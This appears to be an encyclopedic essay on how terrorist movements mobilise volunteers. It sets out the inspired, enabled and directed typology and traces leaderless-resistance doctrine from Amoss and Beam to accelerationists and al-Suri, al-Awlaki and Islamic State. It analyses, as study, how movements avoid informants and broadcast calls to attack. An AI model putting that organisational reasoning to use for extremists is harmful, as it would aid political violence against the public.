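# Inspired and directed attacks: how movements mobilise volunteers without commanding them

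## What separates an inspired attack from a directed one?

An inspired attack is an act of political violence by someone who responds to a movement's public message but has no operational contact with the movement. A directed attack is one that an organisation orders and supports, usually using people it has trained. Enabled attacks fall between the two, with a local volunteer striking after members of an organisation have personally contacted him and encouraged or advised him from a distance. Officials and researchers came to use these terms mainly for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, but American white supremacists were also arguing in the 1980s for mobilising strangers without commanding them.

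A broadcaster is a person, group or system that publicly urges violence without choosing who will carry it out. A preacher who publishes lectures online can be a broadcaster, and so can the editors of a magazine. The definition includes systems because software could also publish such an appeal. A volunteer is a person who decides to act for a cause whose leaders have neither selected him nor ordered him to act. A pure broadcaster does not know the volunteer's name and may learn of the attack from the news.

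The labels "inspired" and "directed" describe the attacker's relationship with the organisation before the attack. A man who shouts a group's name during an attack may have trained in its camps or only watched its videos, and the two cases look the same to a witness.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Osama bin Laden founded al-Qaeda in the late 1980s, and its operatives killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. Islamic State (also ISIS, ISIL or IS) grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. The two split in February 2014 and have competed since. Hamming (2017), in *Jihadi Competition and Political Preferences*, argues that this rivalry helps explain why Islamic State turned to attacking the West. In June 2014 Islamic State declared a caliphate, a state claiming authority over all Muslims, on land it had seized in Iraq and Syria. It lost the last of that territory in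 March 2019 but survived as an organisation. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, describes branches that still plot attacks and use messaging platforms to guide supporters.

Jackson, in *Groups, Networks, or Movements*, noted that officials used "al-Qaeda" for people in direct contact with bin Laden, for affiliates that used his money, and for anyone inspired by his public statements. Attributing an attack to al-Qaeda can therefore mean that bin Laden chose the target, or only that his statements inspired an attacker he didn't know.

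### One example of each

The November 2015 Paris attacks are the standard example of a directed attack. The plotters included at least eight fighters who had returned from Syria, according to Brisard (2015). The murder of a police couple in Magnanville, near Paris, in June 2016 is an example of an enabled attack. The killer, Larossi Abballa, had been in direct contact with Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State in the Middle East, according to the Centre d'analyse du terrorisme's *FOCUS Rachid Kassim* (2022). The shooting at an Orlando nightclub the same month is an example of an inspired attack. Official testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2016) in July treated it as the work of a homegrown extremist.

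American officials use the same three categories. Rasmussen (2017), then director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, described a spectrum of Islamic State plots in his Senate testimony, *Threats to the Homeland*. In inspired plots, the attackers had no direct ties to the group. In enabled plots, the group contacted individuals over secure communications to prompt an attack. In directed plots, it gave direct support from Iraq and Syria. Islamic State had made a similar classification in a February 2016 issue of one of its magazines, quoted in *Foreign Terrorist Attacks by the Islamic State, 2002-2016* (Orton, 2017). It sorted attacks by the group's level of involvement, from the "classical" attack that the top leadership organises and orders to isolated actions.

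The middle category is the least settled of the three. It took shape as researchers noticed virtual planners, members of an armed group who guide a volunteer in another country through online messages. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, call these plots a hybrid between networked plots, for which an organisation provides training and money, and inspired ones. They also quote Michael Steinbach, then a senior FBI official, who called them a hybrid "between directed and enabled", so analysts do not always mean the same thing by "enabled". Steinbach described the work itself more clearly, saying that the planner motivates somebody, shows him a menu of targets and leaves the rest to him.

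### Six types of link

Before this vocabulary took hold, analysts mostly sorted jihadist plots into "top-down" and "bottom-up". Bruce Hoffman and Marc Sageman argued bitterly over which described al-Qaeda. Hegghammer and Nesser (2015), in *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West*, considered the dichotomy outdated. Many plots were plainly neither, and without agreed criteria, analysts classified the same plot differently. They therefore reviewed the al-Qaeda-related plots in Europe in the 2000s and identified six common types of link between leaders and attackers. Each type is defined by something an investigator could in principle observe, such as a stay in a training camp or an exchange of messages.

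The first four columns below follow their paper. The last maps each type onto the three-way division.

| Type | Name | What passes between organisation and attacker | Example | Three-way label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training and top-level directives | He trains in the organisation's heartland, top leaders give him the task, and the organisation supports his preparations materially | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Directed |
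| 2 | Training and mid-level directives | He trains there, and mid-ranking members encourage a more or less specified attack; he has little or no contact with the top and gets little or no material help | Mohammed Merah, France, 2012 | Directed, at the weak end |
| 3 | Training | He trains there, but nobody tells him to attack in the West; he decides to, believing that the organisation wants it | Mohammed Geele, who trained with the Somali group al-Shabaab and tried to kill a Danish cartoonist in 2010 | No clean fit; nearest to directed |
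| 4 | Remote contact with directives | He communicates one-to-one with members from afar and receives personal instructions to attack | Rajib Karim, whom the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki instructed by email in 2010 | Enabled |
| 5 | Remote contact without directives | He communicates one-to-one with members, who give no instructions to attack | Nidal Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman, who exchanged emails with al-Awlaki | Enabled or inspired, depending on what they discussed |
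| 6 | Sympathy, no contact | He shows support for the group but never communicates with anyone in it | Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed a British member of parliament in 2010 after following al-Awlaki's online lectures | Inspired |

Al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American who worked with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, appears in three of the rows. He instructed Karim and corresponded with Hasan, while Choudhry watched him on a screen. Because the same man can be a planner for one follower and a broadcaster for another, it makes sense to classify each link rather than the man.

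Most of the types are easy to classify. Type 4 is the typical enabled attack, and an article in HSToday identifies it with what later writers called virtually planned plots. Type 5 can be either enabled or inspired. If the distant member encouraged the volunteer or gave him practical advice, the attack counts as enabled even though the member gave no order. Hasan and al-Awlaki did not discuss operations, so by the definition above Hasan's attack was inspired, despite the emails.

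Type 3 is the hardest to place in the three-way division. The organisation made the man capable of an attack but did not order him to carry one out. "Directed" overstates its role, "inspired" is wrong for someone who has lived in its camps, and "enabled" normally means help from a distance. When Hegghammer and Nesser want fewer categories, they avoid this difficulty by grouping types 1 to 4 as "high-involvement" plots and types 5 and 6 as "low-involvement" ones. A high-involvement plot may be either directed or enabled, so their totals are not directly comparable with official figures on directed attacks.

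Each plot is coded with a single value, the highest level of contact that the evidence supports. If a man trained in a camp and later received instructions by telephone, his plot is coded under training, and the telephone contact is not coded separately. The coding assumes that links can be ranked by strength, with a camp binding a man more closely than a stream of messages, and an order from the top meaning more than one from the middle. Hegghammer and Nesser acknowledge that this need not always hold, but say it does in most situations.

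### Four questions inside one scale

The six types are points on a scale that combines several factors into a single number for each plot. At least four of these factors can vary independently: who chose the target, who supplied the skill and the money, who set the timing, and who knew in advance.

Suppose a movement's leaders are abroad, and a warehouse worker called Paul has read its magazine for a year without leaving his home town. He picks a target because of a private grudge, uses his own wages and has had no training. A week before the planned attack, he writes to a member of the movement he found online. The member welcomes the plan but tells him to wait nine more days so that the attack falls on an anniversary, and Paul waits.

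This plot gets the highest possible score on timing, since the movement fixed the day. It scores fairly high on advance knowledge, because one member knew, though the leaders perhaps did not. It scores zero on target and on skill and money. Paul is a type 4 in the typology if "wait nine days" counts as an instruction to attack and a type 5 if it doesn't, though that distinction is a quibble. Geele ranks higher than Paul either way. Al-Shabaab had trained Geele, but as Hegghammer and Nesser describe the case, nobody there had told him to attack in the West, or when.

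Which of the two was more directed depends on why one is asking. Police hoping to stop an attack care most about who knew beforehand, because those people may talk or investigators may find their messages. Someone estimating the damage will look at skill and money. For a movement that wants its violence to carry a particular meaning, the target and the date matter most.

Mullins (2017), in *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism*, also argues that the three-way division glosses over the complexity of attackers' connections to others. He prefers four tiers. The bottom tier holds people who are more or less socially isolated and inspired by the ideology. Above them are people who know other extremists but operate independently, then people who coordinate with a wider network, and at the top people whom a foreign organisation trains, funds and supplies. The second tier is the improvement,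 because an attacker can have many extremist friends and still plan everything himself, and calling him "inspired" leaves those friends out. Mullins treats all such labels, including his own, as relative terms with blurred edges, and says it is hard to judge where contact ends and control begins.

The number of attackers does not determine whether an attack is inspired or directed. Two friends who have never spoken to any organisation can mount an inspired attack together, and an organisation can train a lone actor and send him out. A lone actor is a person who carries out an attack by himself, whatever social ties he had before.

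### Plots and attacks

A plot is any serious plan for violence, and an attack is a plot that somebody carried out. A good deal of confusion about this subject comes from comparing counts of plots with counts of attacks.

A count of serious plots needs criteria that exclude mere boasts in chat rooms. Hegghammer and Nesser included a plot only if more than one media report cited it and there was some evidence of weapons and a reasonably defined target. It also had to involve an intent to do serious physical harm to people, at least one identifiable perpetrator with radical Islamist motives, and a planned location on Western soil. They found 69 such plots between January 2011 and June 2015, of which 19 became attacks. They included the failed plots because they wanted to measure how much plotting was going on, not just how much the police had missed.

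Plot attrition, the loss of plots to arrest, failure or abandonment, does not affect all kinds of plot equally. If one kind is easier to detect, a list of completed attacks will make it look rarer than it was. Counting plots introduces a different distortion. Undercover operatives took part in between 11 and 14 of the 25 American plots listed, and in none of the European or Australian ones. Hegghammer and Nesser suspect that a few of the American plots would have fizzled out if an agent had not supplied the fake weapon.

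### What a movement trades away

To direct an attack, an organisation has to find a recruit, judge whether he is sincere, train him, get him into place, pay expenses and tell him what to do. Each step adds someone who knows about the plot or leaves evidence that investigators can find, and anyone involved may be an informer. The danger remains even when the organisation only gives advice from afar. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes describe a 2016 case in which an Islamic State planner introduced his American recruit to a supposed supporter, who was working for the FBI, so that the two could plan an attack together.

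A movement that stops commanding its attackers avoids most of this exposure. There is no courier to follow, and an arrested volunteer cannot betray leaders he has never met. He may still give himself away. Mullins notes that lone attackers tend to reveal their beliefs, and sometimes their plans, to people around them. But nobody inside the organisation knows about him, so an informer there cannot expose him.

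One disadvantage of an inspired attack is that the volunteer may lack skill. Nobody has trained or tested him, and he must make do with what he can get. In the Washington Examiner's *US counterterrorism director*, Rasmussen gave the official view that attacks backed by an organisation's command structure and resources can be larger, more complex and more lethal. He immediately added that he did not want to minimise what a single armed person can do.

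The movement also gives up control over the target, the date and the choice of attacker, who may be unstable or may be settling a personal score in its name. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a leader wants others to pursue his aims but cannot fully observe or control them. Armed groups with a chain of command have this problem too. When junior Islamic State members in Syria began urging followers at home to attack, Hegghammer and Nesser could not tell whether the leaders wanted deniability or the juniors had got carried away. Broadcasting makes the problem much worse because the leader does not know who his agents are.

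Someone who inspires attacks can't easily call them off, because a published appeal stays in circulation. A commander can cancel an operation as long as he can still reach the attackers. Abizaid (2022), who then headed the National Counterterrorism Center, told the Senate that foreign terrorist groups were making fewer appeals for lone sympathisers to attack, but that sympathisers were still drawing inspiration from the old magazines.

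## Why did American white supremacists turn to leaderless resistance?

Leaderless resistance is a doctrine under which individuals and tiny cells act for a shared cause without headquarters or orders. American white supremacists adopted it in the 1980s and early 1990s, when informants, lawsuits and prosecutions made it dangerous to belong to their organisations. The name and basic idea came from a retired American intelligence officer, who had conceived of it with Poland in mind.

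### Amoss and the Polish underground

Ulius Louis Amoss worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. After leaving the forces in 1946, he founded a private intelligence service. *Global Private Eye Dwells in Constant Air of Mystery* (Folliard, 1953), a newspaper profile, introduced the service to the public.

Accounts of Amoss's essay disagree about its date. Garfinkel, in *Leaderless resistance today*, connects it with a fear in the early 1960s that communists were about to take over the United States. Mareš (2020), in *Leaderless Resistance*, and Berlet (2008), in *Leaderless Counterterrorism Strategy*, both date it to 1953, and Mareš gives 17 April 1962 as the date of a reprint. The guide to the University of Oregon Libraries' *Ulius L. Amoss papers* records that he died on 9 November 1961, so he can't have written anything new for 1962. The earlier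 date is almost certainly right, and the posthumous reprint probably caused the confusion. Berlet adds, on the word of a researcher who had studied Amoss, that a freelancer rewrote the text for the reprint, so some sentences now quoted as Amoss's may be the freelancer's.

Amoss thought that Western agencies were losing the underground struggle of the Cold War because they ran resistance in Eastern Europe through exile political organisations, which communist agents had penetrated. According to Mareš, Amoss's main example was Freedom and Independence, a Polish underground organisation whose leader the secret police had identified and forced to work for them. Amoss also described how the Polish authorities arrested parachutists from an American intelligence school in West Germany because informers among the exiles had told Warsaw about them.

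Amoss proposed leaving secret work to small, strictly isolated groups and keeping exile politicians out of it. He wanted a spontaneous movement among the wider population, writing that "we do not need 'leaders'; we need leading ideas". Western intelligence would supply the ideas and support whatever grew from them. Amoss expected the movement to produce leaders in time, and Mareš reads him as wanting the West to work with them. Having no leader was a way to start a movement under occupation, where most people hated the occupier.

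The essay had little effect at the time. In 1961 anti-Castro exiles dropped leaflets over Cuba calling for "phantom cells", but Berlet reports no apparent connection between Amoss and the leaflets.

### Tommasi, then Beam

The American neo-Nazi Joseph Tommasi reached a similar position after losing patience with the main American Nazi party's plan to build a mass following first. He argued that a few committed people could begin the fight without one. He led the National Socialist Liberation Front, a small Californian group that broke with the party in the early 1970s, and a member of his former party shot him dead in 1975. Jeffrey Kaplan's 1997 article *Leaderless Resistance* traces the American version of the doctrine to Tommasi's group, against the usual view that it began in the 1980s, but credits Louis Beam with the first comprehensive definition. Beam credited Amoss in both versions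 of his essay, so Tommasi seems to have been a forerunner rather than a direct influence on him.

Beam was a Vietnam veteran who ran the Texas branch of the Knights of the Ku Klux Klan. *Founding Fathers of the Modern American Neo-Nazi Movement* (Lewis and Ingram, 2023) describes how he lost the branch after the Klan joined white fishermen in a 1981 campaign to frighten Vietnamese refugees out of the Texas shrimping trade. Klansmen patrolled the water with rifles and an effigy of a lynched refugee. The Vietnamese Fishermen's Association sued, naming Beam personally. The court ordered a halt to the intimidation and in 1982 permanently barred the Klan from operating as a private army, so Beam's training camps had to close.

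The case was one of several. According to Lewis and Ingram, the fear of civil suits made Klan groups reluctant to form chapters, name officers or expand across state lines. Such formal organisation gave plaintiffs somebody to sue. Klansmen also had older reasons to distrust each other, since the FBI had filled the Klan with informants during a covert programme against it from 1964 to 1971. Beam had by now moved to Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi group with a compound in Idaho. He published "Leaderless Resistance" in a Klan newsletter in May 1983.

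### Beam's argument

Beam describes the usual organisation as a pyramid, with a leader at the top and the mass of members at the bottom. He says armies and ladies' garden clubs both have this shape. He thinks it is suicidal for a movement fighting its own government, because an investigator can follow the chain of command upwards. In the central passage, quoted in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare* (Joosse, 2014), he argues that an infiltrator can destroy everything below the level he reaches, and often people above him as well. Electronic surveillance increases the danger, since the police may be able to map the chain of command without an infiltrator.

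The traditional remedy is to divide the members into cells that do not know each other, as communist undergrounds did. A captured member can then betray only a handful of people. Beam objects that these cells still report to a headquarters. Somebody there has to know how to reach each cell to instruct and supply it, and an informer in that position can give all of them away.

Beam's scheme therefore has no central command. Its "phantom cells", some consisting of one man, report to nobody and receive no instructions. Garfinkel makes the definition exact by ruling out two-way command links up and down the movement. By that definition, a leader who directs several otherwise separate cells is running a hub-and-spoke network, not leaderless resistance.

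Without a commander, people need another way to know what to do and when. Beam argues that "no one need issue an order to anyone," because everyone can follow the news through newspapers, leaflets and computers, and people who share a philosophy will see for themselves what an event requires.

The argument is strong up to this point, and Amoss's Polish examples show that the danger from informers was real. But the rest of it depends on Beam's claim that members of any movement "generally react to given situations in similar ways", which he calls "certainly true" and does not defend.

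### Do people with the same beliefs act alike?

For the doctrine to work as a strategy, enough believers have to act, choose targets that make sense to other believers, and attack close enough together in time to have a combined effect. Shared belief might produce one of these results without the others.

Joosse thinks anyone who studies social movements should be sceptical of the claim, and calls it uncharacteristically simplistic of Beam. It is odd coming from him, since Lewis and Ingram describe a Klan divided by disputes over money and power, and say Beam himself was adding Odinism, a revived Norse religion, and Christian Identity, a racist theology, to his Klan beliefs. Yet he expected members of this divided movement to agree, without communicating, on when to start a war.

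People who share an enemy may still choose different targets. Garfinkel reprints Berlet's chronology of the movement, which includes an attack in November 1983, six months after the essay came out. Associates of a militant Christian Identity group attacked a pawnshop owner because they wrongly thought he was Jewish. Their ideology defined whom to hate but could not correct a factual mistake, and they had no superior to check the target. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, discusses a later case of a different kind, in which a young attacker in Slovakia considered Jews his main enemy but attacked a gay bar.

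Coordinating when volunteers act is harder still. Beam says they will act when they feel the time is ripe, or when others go first. But people who rely on their own judgement will act at different times, and if most of them wait for a cue, there may never be one. Suppose 5,000 people accept the doctrine, and some outrage moves one in a thousand of them to violence over the following year. There would be five attacks, months apart, in five places. The police would treat them as five separate crimes, and the other 4,995 believers would see no uprising to join.

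A weaker version of Beam's claim holds up. Garfinkel points out that political tracts set an agenda by naming classes of target, and that an attack on a new kind of target gives other sympathisers the idea. Believers can come to act more alike by copying each other. But they then depend on whoever acted last and on how the news media report the attack, so a movement may end up following its most reckless member.

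David Lane, a white supremacist ideologue and Odinist, wanted to keep some control over recruits' beliefs. In 1993 he proposed that a legal political arm should educate recruits, who would cut every provable tie with it before they turned to violence. Joosse objects that although this separation protects the political arm, it also means recruits can drift away from its ideas with nobody to correct them.

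### Fort Smith, Ruby Ridge and Estes Park

Beam wrote the first version of his essay before most of the events that people now use to explain it. In the mid-1980s federal prosecutors prosecuted the violent groups around Aryan Nations, including The Order, a gang of robbers and murderers, and won nearly every case. In 1987 they pursued the movement's leaders. A grand jury indicted Beam and 13 other prominent white supremacists, most of them for seditious conspiracy, and prosecutors alleged that the plot to overthrow the government began at an Aryan Nations congress in 1983. Beam fled to Mexico, and the FBI put him on its most-wanted list. Police caught him in Guadalajara that November after his wife shot and badly wounded a Mexican officer.

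In April 1988, an all-white jury in Fort Smith, Arkansas, acquitted all the defendants. According to Lewis and Ingram, Beam said "to hell with the federal government" outside the courthouse and announced that he was leaving the movement to write books and raise children. He then founded a quarterly, *The Seditionist*, named after the crime the government had failed to prove, and reprinted a revised version of his essay there in February 1992.

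Beam had argued for leaderless resistance five years before the Fort Smith trial, and the leaders tried there were acquitted, so the trial doesn't fully explain why the movement turned away from leaders. It did give Beam a reputation and a story to go with his essay. He could say that the government had tried to imprison him for what he said and the people he knew, and readers could see from the earlier convictions what happened to men who joined a gang.

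The Ruby Ridge siege began six months after the reprint. Randy Weaver, a white separatist in northern Idaho, had sold two illegally shortened shotguns to a federal informant. Agents offered him leniency if he would inform on Aryan Nations, and he refused. He then failed to appear in court. When marshals came to his property in August 1992, a gunfight and an eleven-day siege followed, in which a deputy marshal, Weaver's wife and their 14-year-old son died. For Beam's readers, the case was a strong illustration of his argument because it had begun with an informant and an attempt to recruit another.

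That October Pete Peters, a Christian Identity pastor, called a meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, to discuss a response. About 160 men came, from groups that often had little to do with each other, and Beam spoke. Peters included the leaderless resistance essay in his printed report of the meeting, so it reached well beyond the readers of a small racist quarterly.

Ruby Ridge was also about as good a test of Beam's prediction as the movement could have had, because everyone in it had heard about the event and interpreted it in the same way. A conference followed, and over the next two years a wave of militias formed, many with names, officers and public meetings. Beam had told people to avoid this sort of organisation, but those who felt threatened mostly wanted company. Berlet says that Beam played a part in developing the militia movement, though he did not devise the doctrine for it.

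### A strategy or an excuse?

J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, argues in Defense One's *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019) that leaderless resistance is a bad strategy whose success people have exaggerated. The article appeared in the week after a white supremacist murdered shoppers in El Paso, Texas. Fair Observer's *Lone Wolf Attacks Prove Louis Beam Was Right* (2019), published four days after the shooting, took the opposite view because the FBI had been unable to identify such attackers in advance. Both can be right, since Beam's advice has merit if the aim is for some attackers to escape detection until they strike, while Berger is asking whether the attacks help the movement. He notes that massacres may have hurt white nationalists at a time when ordinary politics was giving them much of what they wanted.

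In 2003, Garfinkel called the adoption of leaderless resistance "an admission of failure". He thinks the structure makes a cause hard to destroy but almost incapable of winning, because nobody can plan a campaign, negotiate a settlement or stop the violence once it has served its purpose. He also suspects Beam's motives, since a man who tells others to fight without leaders can still become famous as the thinker behind them and, in the United States, claim that his writings are protected speech. Garfinkel notes that this protection has limits, citing a federal appeals court ruling on threats published on an anti-abortion website, but the writer is still in a safer position than the volunteer.

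Kaplan also sees the movement as weak, but does not treat the doctrine as empty. *No Longer Alone* (Kaplan, 2022) argues that the radical right adopted it "by necessity", because it could not organise securely, and that Beam's idea became practical only with cheap home computing. *The New Media and the Rise of Exhortatory Terrorism* (Michael, 2013) puts more weight on the outside world, which Michael thinks has become less hospitable to large clandestine groups. His other work cites the loss of state sponsors after the Cold War, closer cooperation between governments after 2001, and technology that lets small groups do more. These changes explain the doctrine's later spread better than its origin, because Beam was writing in 1983, when the Soviet Union still existed, and his camps had been closed by a lawsuit that fishermen brought.

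*Leaderless Resistance and the Loneliness of Lone Wolves* (Joosse, 2017) describes the doctrine as rhetoric that lifts the spirits of both ideologues and would-be attackers. An ageing Klansman with no followers can tell himself that phantom cells exist, and an isolated man with a grudge can think of himself as one of them. On this reading, the doctrine could excuse a movement's collapse and still encourage violence by giving a lonely man's crime a larger meaning.

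The record of the first 25 years supports the view that the doctrine was an excuse. Joosse says that acts of the kind Beam hoped for were relatively rare on the far right, and Mareš finds little practical effect before the mid-2010s. The members of The Order shared Beam's writings but still formed a gang with a leader and an oath. Kaplan discussed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing as a possible case without deciding whether it was one, though the bomber's lawyer later said that his client had read Beam. Berlet goes further and argues that almost none of the supposed cases qualify, because the perpetrators had earlier ties to groups that promoted violence. That test is too strict, because Lane's plan required volunteers to have such ties and cut them before acting, and a man who learned his ideas in a group may still have chosen his target alone. But even a looser test yields few cases, although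 the doctrine was meant to bring down a government.

### The accelerationists

By 2010 American white supremacists had largely lost the option of organising under leaders. Gruen (2010), in *Leadership vs. Leaderless Resistance*, observed that the leaders of the big hierarchical groups, such as Aryan Nations, had died or gone to prison and that their organisations had broken up. The movement that replaced them was mostly online. Its most violent wing consists of accelerationists, who want terrorism to hasten the collapse of society so that a white state can replace it. Accelerationists draw on both American versions of leaderless resistance. Lewis and Ingram find that they revere Beam's doctrine and the writings of James Mason, whom Tommasi influenced early on.

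Berger thinks that social media may have given the doctrine a second chance. He calls the new pattern distributed leadership, meaning that many people each influence a few others, instead of everybody following one or two famous men. When Beam abolished orders, he also abolished the comrades who praise a man, shame him and keep him to his word, and few people will risk their lives because of a newsletter. An online forum can supply some of that praise and pressure without anyone giving a command. Paula Granger's review of the research, the subject of HSToday's *CTEC Releases Paper on How the Internet Fuels Lone Actor Political Violence*, likewise concludes that online spaces lower the barriers to action and foster leaderless resistance. But Berger thought it too early to say whether scattered attacks would ever amount to a resistance, and Mareš doubts that all the recent attackers even saw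 themselves as part of one. Several named earlier killers as their inspiration, which is a weaker tie than the movement Beam had in mind.

The forums also bring back some of the danger Beam was trying to escape. Terrorgram, a network of accelerationist channels on the messaging service Telegram, had organisers whom American prosecutors could identify and charge. Brandon Russell, the founder of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, encouraged volunteers in private messages to attack the electricity supply around Baltimore, rather than leaving them to draw their own conclusions from the news. That makes the plot an enabled one in the terms used earlier. One of the recipients was an FBI informant. A federal jury convicted Russell of conspiracy in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison that August.

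## How did jihadist groups come to call for individual attacks?

Jihadist groups developed a similar doctrine in a different way. It is usually called individual jihad, in which sympathisers attack where they live on their own initiative. A Syrian strategist drew the idea from a failed uprising and the loss of safe havens, and an American-born preacher promoted it in a magazine for English-speaking readers. Islamic State then broadcast it worldwide in 2014 and again in 2024.

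### Al-Suri's case against secret hierarchies

Mustafa Setmariam Nasar, better known by his pen name Abu Musab al-Suri, had belonged to the kind of organisation he came to reject. Middle East Quarterly's review of Brynjar Lia's biography, *Architect of Global Jihad* (2010), traces his career. In 1980, aged 21, he joined the Combatant Vanguard, a Syrian Islamist rebel group. He soon had to flee to Jordan, where he joined the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood. In February 1982 Syrian forces responded to the Brotherhood's uprising by levelling much of Hama. Al-Suri later fought in Afghanistan, was by his own account among the founders of al-Qaeda, and in the mid-1990s worked from London as something like bin Laden's media adviser. The two men quarrelled so badly that bin Laden proposed they keep apart to preserve their mutual respect.

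Lia, a Norwegian scholar of jihadism, explains al-Suri's doctrine in *Al-Suri's Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training*, published in Terrorism Monitor. In 1991 al-Suri published 900 pages on why the Syrian uprising failed. His main work, the 1,600-page *Call to Global Islamic Resistance*, appeared on jihadist websites in January 2005, and he was in custody in Pakistan before the end of that year.

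Al-Suri argued that the *tanzim*, the secret hierarchical organisation that tries to overthrow one government, was obsolete. Its hierarchy had always been a weakness, because the capture of one member endangered everyone else. He thought this weakness had become fatal after the Cold War, when governments began to cooperate against terrorism and closed the sanctuaries that such groups had relied on.

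He also thought the war had changed because Western powers had moved around 1990 from controlling Muslim countries indirectly to occupying them, starting with the American deployment to Saudi Arabia before the Gulf War. He believed that an organisation built for a revolution in one country was unsuited to fighting an enemy present in many, so the revolution would have to be postponed.

### "System, not organisation"

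Al-Suri's best-known slogan is *nizam, la tanzim*, "system, not organisation". By a system he meant a common aim, a common doctrine and a programme of self-education that anybody could take up, alone or with a few trusted friends. No organisation would run operations, and the only commanders would be the heads of small cells. Leaders would give only general guidance, and the movement would discourage direct ties between them and attackers.

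In this scheme education has to replace the chain of command, and al-Suri had strong views about education because he had been an instructor. Tens of thousands of volunteers had passed through the Afghan camps between 1986 and 1992, and more had come under the Taliban, but a great many went home with no intention of fighting anyone. In an interview that Lia quotes, al-Suri complained that they arrived "with empty heads" and left the same way. He concluded that conviction had to come before weapons, and that training should move out of the camps and into ordinary homes. He hoped this would make the struggle a mass movement instead of the work of an elite. Lia remarks that revolutionary theorists of all kinds have had that ambition, without much success.

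Al-Suri's complaint about the camps weakens the case for his own remedy. If face-to-face teaching taught recruits little, it isn't obvious why a document on a website would teach them more. A reader who misunderstands it has no instructor to notice the mistake, and may act on it. The best reply is that the camps attracted adventurers, while someone who works through 1,600 pages unprompted is probably committed already. Even if that is true, it helps only if enough people read the book.

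### Individual attacks and open fronts

Al-Suri did not expect scattered attacks to win a war alone. He wanted to combine them with what he called open fronts, places where jihadists fight openly from permanent bases, as they had in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Chechnya. Fighters would join a front where one existed, and autonomous cells would attack everywhere else.

*A Man, A Plan, So What?* (Etches, 2019) reconstructs the stages of insurgency that al-Suri envisaged. The insurgents begin with small, cautious operations meant to exhaust the security forces. They then take greater risks and seize territory when they can. In the last stage, they consolidate territory and fight a regular war, supported by terrorism.

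But al-Suri acknowledged that fronts are hard to open. He concluded that individual terrorism was in reality the only option for most jihadists, even though this part of his plan could not win alone.

Al-Suri's structure closely resembles Beam's, with small cells, no orders, and shared ideas in place of a headquarters that informers could betray. A review of *Architect of Global Jihad* calls al-Suri a pioneer of "leaderless resistance". But Beam was reacting to informers and a lawsuit in the United States, while al-Suri was reacting to a crushed uprising and the loss of sanctuaries. Al-Suri also wanted individual attacks to accompany open warfare, which Beam's followers had no prospect of waging, and he planned to teach volunteers what Beam assumed they would work out from the news. Al-Suri cited Western military writing freely, so he could have come across the American doctrine, but he could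 also have reached the idea on his own. Anyone who has watched one arrest lead to the next can think of removing the links between members, as Amoss had done with Poland in mind.

### Al-Awlaki and *Inspire*

Al-Suri's treatise was too long to mobilise many people. Etches quotes the analyst Clint Watts as saying that "jihadis like their solutions to be quick". Anwar al-Awlaki, the preacher who instructed Rajib Karim and corresponded with Nidal Hasan, offered a quicker version in *Inspire*, an online English-language magazine that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched in 2010. Al-Awlaki and his co-editor, the American Samir Khan, saw the magazine as putting al-Suri's vision into practice, and they printed extracts from al-Suri's work.

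Al-Awlaki and Khan, the editors of *Inspire*, wrote for Muslims in Western countries who were more at home in English than in Arabic and had never met a member of al-Qaeda. They wanted to persuade these readers that they did not need to meet one. Older recruitment material had mostly invited people to travel and join a group. *Inspire* presented an attack at home as a religious duty that a reader could fulfil without travelling or asking permission. As editors, al-Awlaki and Khan addressed a general audience rather than commanding particular attackers.

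The magazine's effect is hard to separate from that of al-Awlaki's recorded lectures. Roshonara Choudhry, who followed the lectures, stabbed a member of parliament in May 2010, before the first issue came out, so the magazine was not necessary in her case. The magazine added a regular publication in which each new attack could serve as an example to later readers.

An American drone strike killed both editors in September 2011, but sympathisers were still drawing on the old magazines more than a decade later, as Abizaid told the Senate.

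### Islamic State's call of September 2014

On 22 September 2014 Islamic State's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, called on sympathisers in Western countries to attack where they were, without waiting for anyone's advice. The group had declared its caliphate three months earlier, and American air strikes against it had begun in August. Its magazine *Dabiq* soon published an English translation of the speech. Unlike al-Awlaki, who had addressed a niche readership, al-Adnani spoke for a group that held cities and had a very large following on social media.

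The day after the speech, a man stabbed two counterterrorism police officers in Australia. People don't become extremists overnight, so the speech could at most have affected when he attacked, or persuaded him to act when he was already close to violence.

Australia is a clear example of the wider pattern because it has had few enough cases to count. Researchers know of four jihadist plots there between 2000 and 2009, three of them connected to al-Qaeda or the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Between September 2014 and December 2024 there were 30, or about three a year.

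The attacks were mostly crude. Eleven of the 30 plots killed or injured someone. Those 11 attacks killed seven people in all, and none killed more than two. Most were stabbings by a lone actor. Police stopped the most ambitious plans, including a 2017 plot against an airliner whose plotters took instructions from Islamic State members abroad. Some attackers understood little about the cause. The man who took hostages in a Sydney café in December 2014 brought the wrong flag and demanded that the police find him an Islamic State one.

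Al-Adnani's speech does not explain the whole increase. In the same months Islamic State was winning battles, publishing constantly and attracting recruits from around the world, and any of this could have moved a sympathiser to violence. Australia also restricted the travel of suspected extremists, so some people who might have gone to fight in Syria stayed at home. It is easier to explain why most of the attacks took little skill, since al-Adnani had asked for attacks that needed no training.

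### How much did al-Suri matter?

The link between al-Suri's book and these attacks may be less direct than many writers have claimed. Etches, a sceptic, tested part of this claim by comparing al-Suri's advice with the conduct of al-Qaeda in Iraq, the forerunner of Islamic State, between 2003 and 2011. The two agreed on four of his ten points of comparison. The group built itself up largely as al-Suri recommended, but fought differently. Al-Suri had advised insurgents to win over the population, avoid early provocations and hold off from defending territory until late in the campaign. The Iraqi group bullied the tribes of western Iraq until they took up arms against it, set out early to start a sectarian war, and fought hard to keep Fallujah in 2004.

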